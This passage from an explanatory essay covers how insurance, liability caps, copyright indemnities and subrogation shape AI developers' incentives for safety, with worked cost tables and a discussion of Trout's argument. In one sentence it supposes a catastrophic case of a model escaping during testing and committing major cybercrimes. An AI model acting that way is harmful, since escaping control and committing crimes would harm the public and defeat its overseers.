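Vendors also buy insurance against claims that their products or services failed. Such claims made up a quarter of the value of Allianz Commercial's large cyber claims in the first half of 2025. Insurers could reward a vendor directly for a safer product by lowering its premium, but Allianz Commercial, Trout and colleagues, and Schwarcz and Wolff give no example of a vendor that changed a product for this reason.

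Conditions of cover probably affected vendors more than premiums did. When insurers began to insist on multi-factor authentication, a product that didn't support it became a problem for every customer that needed cover. Vendors could tell from the requirement what to add, without seeing any customer's insurance bill.

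## How much of the charge reaches the AI developer

Contracts often keep a loss from reaching the company whose product caused it. Suppose a hotel chain manages its bookings with an AI agent, and the agent's builder buys the underlying model from a developer. The model misreads a date, and the agent cancels the rooms of 1,000 guests, who each pay an extra $500 to stay somewhere else.

The guests booked with the hotel chain, so they claim the $500,000 from it, just as Air Canada's passenger claimed from the airline. The chain then seeks compensation from the builder, but their contract caps the builder's liability at the $60,000 the chain paid it over the past twelve months, much as OpenAI's standard terms do. The builder then seeks compensation from the model developer, whose terms exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow indirectly from a fault, such as lost profits or claims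 by a customer's own customers. AI providers often disclaim these damages, according to Xu and colleagues.

| Company | Pays out | Recovers | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain (deployer) | $500,000 | $60,000 | $440,000 |
| Agent builder | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
| Model developer | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The model made the mistake, but its developer pays nothing. If the builder's terms also excluded consequential damages, the hotel chain might bear the whole loss.

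The cap also removes much of the builder's reward for limiting the damage. If the builder had made the agent stop after 200 cancellations, the guests would have lost $100,000 instead of $500,000. The builder would still have owed $60,000, so the hotel chain would have received the entire benefit.

Other terms make the customer responsible for checking the product. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, the customer is responsible for judging the model's outputs, and Anthropic isn't responsible for third-party features the customer chooses to use. Under a clause like that, a builder that connects its agent to an outside booking tool is also responsible for the tool's faults.

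A liability cap binds only the companies that agreed to it. Someone with no contract can sue any company in the chain, but they must prove it was at fault. Large customers can also negotiate higher caps, and courts may refuse to enforce a cap after gross negligence. Most deployers can't rely on these exceptions. Xu and colleagues say that organizations keep a person in the workflow so that somebody is accountable for costly mistakes. This prevents some accidents, but it gives up part of the savings from automation and doesn't improve the model.

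### Copyright indemnities

Copyright claims are different because model developers have promised to pay many of them. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers against copyright claims over their AI products and to cover the resulting costs (an indemnity).

Microsoft's promise applied only if the customer used the content filters and other guardrails built into the product. Google's promise about outputs excluded customers who deliberately tried to infringe someone's rights. Under conditions like these, the deployer knows clearly what it has to do, such as leave the filter on, and the developer remains responsible for what gets through.

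Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's prospectus discloses uncapped indemnities. The model developer paid nothing toward the hotel chain's $500,000 loss from cancelled rooms. If the chain's agent had instead copied a travel guide and the publisher had won $500,000, a developer with an uncapped copyright indemnity would have paid all of it. The contracts therefore give the developer a much stronger reason to stop its model from copying text than to stop it from misreading dates.

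### When an insurer sues the developer

If the hotel chain has insurance, its insurer pays the guests and can then try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, a right called subrogation. In principle, this could make the company able to fix a fault pay for it, even though the deployer bought the insurance.

But the insurer takes over only the rights its policyholder had. If the hotel chain could recover no more than $60,000 from the builder, the same limit applies to its insurer. Business contracts also often waive subrogation altogether.

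Small claims are rarely worth pursuing. An insurer with a 50% chance of winning one of the $2,000 claims in the earlier example could expect to recover $1,000. If the legal work cost $1,500, it would do better to drop the claim and leave the loss in the deployer's premium. An insurer with 1,000 claims from the same fault could spread the cost of proving it over $2 million of losses, so insurers are more likely to use subrogation against a developer after a widespread failure than after a run of ordinary mistakes. The insurer would still need logs to distinguish the model's error from the builder's.

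Cover built into a product's price can prevent the insurer from suing the builder to recover a loss. Courts generally don't let an insurer sue its own policyholder over the risk it agreed to insure. If one policy protected both the builder and the hotel chain, the insurer would have to absorb the loss and raise the builder's premium later.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic insure themselves

Model developers buy liability insurance. Trout lists general liability policies, cyber policies, and technology errors and omissions policies, which may pay when a negligently built agent gives wrong information or introduces a bug. In late 2025 he reported that brokers expected existing policies to cover most or all of the AI failures seen so far. Exclusions have become more common since then, so this is less certain.

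The largest claims exceed the insurance developers can buy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, arranged through the broker Aon (Insurance Journal, 2025). One source told the newspaper that the real figure was much lower, but all its sources agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses from multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

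OpenAI was therefore considering self-insurance, or setting money aside to pay claims itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI could draw on roughly $60 billion of investor funds, or 200 times the reported cover. OpenAI had also discussed setting up its own captive insurer, according to the newspaper's account in Briefly's *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms*.

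Anthropic has paid part of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with its own money, though EconoFact says it is unclear how much. In its October 2026 prospectus, the company warns that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also says that its current insurance may not be enough for harm on that scale (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

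Self-insurance can be a better safety signal than bought insurance because the developer keeps whatever it saves on claims, as a manufacturer does with its own warranty. But it saves only on losses that its contracts leave it to cover. In the hotel example, a self-insured model developer would save nothing by training its model to read dates.

A developer's captive insurer could in theory charge each of the developer's product teams by the task. The captive could see test results and logs that an outside insurer can't, and lower a team's charge on the day a fix shipped. No public account describes OpenAI or Anthropic doing this. The developer would control both the charge and the evidence behind it, so a captive couldn't offer customers an independent judgement of safety.

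### The value of a safety improvement

A developer can gain from safety when it keeps part of a lower insurance charge and when the safer system attracts customers:

gain = *n* × *c* × *s* + *m*

Here *n* is the number of tasks, *c* is the cut in the charge per task, *s* is the share of that cut the developer captures, and *m* is the profit from customers who switch to the safer system.

The agent in the earlier example completes three million tasks in three months, at a charge of 3.1 cents each. If its failures halve and the insurer prices the improvement fully, the charge falls by 1.54 cents, saving about $46,000 over those tasks. If the insurer instead gives the agent's own record a weight of 0.12, the charge falls by 0.18 cents, saving about $5,400.

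The agent builder and the model developer still have to divide that saving with the deployers. A builder that pays the premium and sells at a fixed price keeps all of the saving at first. If competitors also become safer and cut their prices, the builder will have to pass some of it on. If the deployers pay the premium instead, the builder gains only by raising its own price or selling more. To get a share, the model developer has to persuade builders to pay more for a safer model. If the builder kept 60% of the $5,400, the deployers 30% and the model developer 10%, the model developer would receive $540.

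More tasks increase the saving and give the insurer more claims to learn from. The table shows what halving failures is worth over three months, assuming that claims are independent and that the insurer pools all customers who use the same version.

| Tasks in three months | Weight on own record | Total saving | Developer captures 25% | Developer captures 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 0.12 | $5,400 | $1,400 | $270 |
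| 30 million | 0.37 | $172,000 | $43,000 | $8,600 |
| 300 million | 1 | $4.6 million | $1.2 million | $230,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 | $46 million | $12 million | $2.3 million |

If three months of an engineer's time costs $100,000, including overheads, a fix that takes one engineer that long will not pay for itself within three months at three million tasks, even if the developer captures the whole saving. At 30 million tasks, the developer has to capture at least 58% of the saving. At 300 million tasks, a 5% share is enough, and the developer would need about 22% to cover a $1 million safety project.

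Savings can last longer than three months, but not indefinitely. If a version lasts eight months and the insurer cuts the price after three, the developer saves money for the remaining five. That raises the total saving at three million tasks to about $9,000.

A large model developer can therefore gain more than a builder even if it receives a much smaller share of each saving. With 5% of the saving on three billion tasks, it would receive $2.3 million, about twice what a builder would receive with 25% on 300 million. The developer would gain this only if insurers credited its model for improvements across many builders' products, and there is little sign that they do so now.

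### Customers who switch

Extra sales can easily earn the builder more than a lower charge would save it. Suppose the builder makes a profit of 4 cents a task. It would match the $5,400 saving by selling 136,000 more tasks in three months, a 4.5% increase. Matching the full $46,000 would take a 38% increase.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* simulated 300 firms over 300 days and found that 84% ended up using AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75% when they couldn't. The number of users was about 13% higher with insurance. If the builder's sales rose by the same proportion, it would gain about $15,000 in three months, nearly three times the saving from the lower charge.

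The figure comes from a simulation in which a small language model made the firms' decisions, so it is weak evidence about real buyers. It also measures the effect of being able to buy insurance, not the effect of a safer product. The AI vendors' risk levels were preset, so they couldn't become safer in response to the insurance market. A vendor in a similar real market would have a strong reason to become insurable, but not necessarily to become safer than insurers required.

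Insured firms in the simulation also stayed with their vendors longer. This helps their current vendors but would make it harder for a safer competitor to win customers. In the formula, insurance could raise the first term while reducing the second.

### Cheaper models and faster releases

Developers also compete to make AI cheaper. Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if a task costs 10 cents to run today, the same performance would cost about 0.8 cents in a year.

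At that rate, the running cost falls by 1.54 cents in 24 days, as much as the builder would save by halving its failures at a fully adjusted price. It falls by 0.18 cents in less than three days. A builder can get some of this saving by switching to a newer model. The model developer must offer cheaper models to keep its customers, so it also needs engineers who could work on safety to work on cutting costs.

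The same trend could make insurance more noticeable. In the example, the 3.1-cent charge starts as 24% of the combined cost of insurance and running the model. After a year, it would be 80% if the task and the charge stayed the same. Deployers would then have more reason to compare charges, and builders would have more reason to reduce them. But developers may use the cheaper computing power to take on longer and riskier tasks, which would change both costs.

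Safety work can also delay a release. If a new version would raise the builder's usage by a quarter, a two-week delay would cost it $5,000 in profit, almost as much as three months of savings at the lower weight. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or withhold a model that needs more testing, and that this could harm its competitive position.

EconoTimes gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as about $16.3 billion, so 1% more sales would have brought in another $163 million. If the company captured a quarter of a 1.54-cent cut in the charge, it would need 42 billion tasks to gain as much. Revenue isn't profit, but the extra sales would still be worth more than the cut in the charge if only half of that revenue were profit.

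A young company may have even less reason to think about claims. A start-up with six months of cash left will probably not spend it on a fix that lowers next year's premium. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm can fail from poor profits or accident costs, and spends less on care than it should when poor profits are the greater danger. Studies have found less safe products or more workplace injuries at firms in financial trouble.

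Some developers may spend more on safety than these sums would justify. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company, as a public benefit corporation, must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects. The formula also leaves out developers' reputation with regulators and their fear of a disaster. These can be strong reasons to make AI safer, but they would exist without a per-use charge.

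### Trout's argument about product accidents

Trout thinks insurance improves safety least when accidents are small and harm the maker's own customers. He calls accidents that harm customers product accidents, and those that harm outsiders non-product accidents. A consumer who loses a little money by following a chatbot's bad advice has suffered a small product accident. A catastrophic non-product accident would be a model escaping during testing and committing major cybercrimes.

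Customers, unlike outsiders, can punish a maker for product accidents by paying less or buying elsewhere. Liability adds a further penalty. If these pressures already make the maker about as careful as it should be, insurance can improve little, and it may reduce care by covering some of the losses. Managers also see small accidents often, so they have less room for wishful thinking about them than about a disaster that has never happened.

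In the more realistic economic models that Trout reviews, makers tend to take too little care when customers can't see how safe a product is. Reputation helps, but less so when there are many competitors. If products are close substitutes, makers may even spend too much on safety to win customers from one another. Trout concludes that insurers can improve care here, but only to a limited extent.

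He also cites the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Kyle Logue, who found that consumer cover such as extended warranties probably makes manufacturers less careful overall. If insurers charge the same for safe and unsafe products, insured customers have less reason to choose the safe one. This finding is especially relevant to insurance built into an AI product's price.

Trout's employer, AIUC, sells insurance for small AI failures of this kind, so his conclusion doesn't serve its commercial interests. It is also a problem for per-use charges, because small, frequent accidents produce enough claims for an insurer to price them by the task, but Trout expects insurance to add least for these. He expects it to add most for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where insurers have hardly any claims from which to calculate a charge.

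The contracts between deployers, builders and model developers weaken his argument when it is applied to AI agents. Liability caps and disclaimers leave deployers with most of their losses, so liability gives the builder and the model developer little incentive to reduce risk. Most of that incentive then has to come from customers, who must recognize risky agents and refuse to pay as much for them.

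### What an itemised charge tells the buyer

Many deployers can't tell which of two agents is safer. The best reply to Trout's argument is that an insurance charge shown separately on the bill could help them tell. Trout accepts part of this reply, since he thinks insurers can credibly vouch for a product's safety.

Suppose one agent costs 21 cents a task and causes 1 cent of expected losses, while a rival costs 20 cents and causes 3 cents. The table shows what each would appear to cost a deployer that either bears its own losses or buys insurance with the same 35% loading.

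| Deployer | Safer agent | Riskier agent | Looks cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninsured, knows the risks | 22.0 cents | 23.0 cents | Safer agent |
| Uninsured, doesn't know the risks | 21.0 cents | 20.0 cents | Riskier agent |
| Insured, one class rate for both | 24.1 cents | 23.1 cents | Riskier agent |
| Insured, separate rate for each | 22.5 cents | 24.6 cents | Safer agent |

If each agent had a separate rate, a deployer that knows nothing about AI safety would make the same choice as one that knows the risks. The developer of the safer agent would gain customers, which would give the other developer a reason to improve. Gaining or losing customers could matter more to a developer than its share of the lower charge, because a developer that loses a customer loses all its profit on that customer's tasks.

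The deployer could make that choice from the total price alone, but itemising the charge helps because insurance rarely covers every loss. In the example, insurance costs 1.5 cents a task for one agent and 4.6 cents for the other. A hotel chain that saw those figures could infer that the second agent would also cause more of the losses that no policy covers, such as guests who never return.

Buyers can fairly compare two agents' insurance charges only if both cover the same job, with the same limits and exclusions. Otherwise, an agent could look safer because its policy excludes the most dangerous failures or because its customers give it less valuable work. A popular model's charge could also be high because one fault could lead to many claims at once. To inform buyers about safety, the insurer would have to quote a rate for a standard task and separate the expected losses from the other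 costs.

Developers with low charges have reason to publish them, which could put pressure on others to do the same, as with warranties. An independent safety rating could give buyers much the same information without anyone buying insurance, as crash ratings do for cars. But an insurer has a financial reason to set its charge accurately, because it has to pay the claims if the charge is too low.
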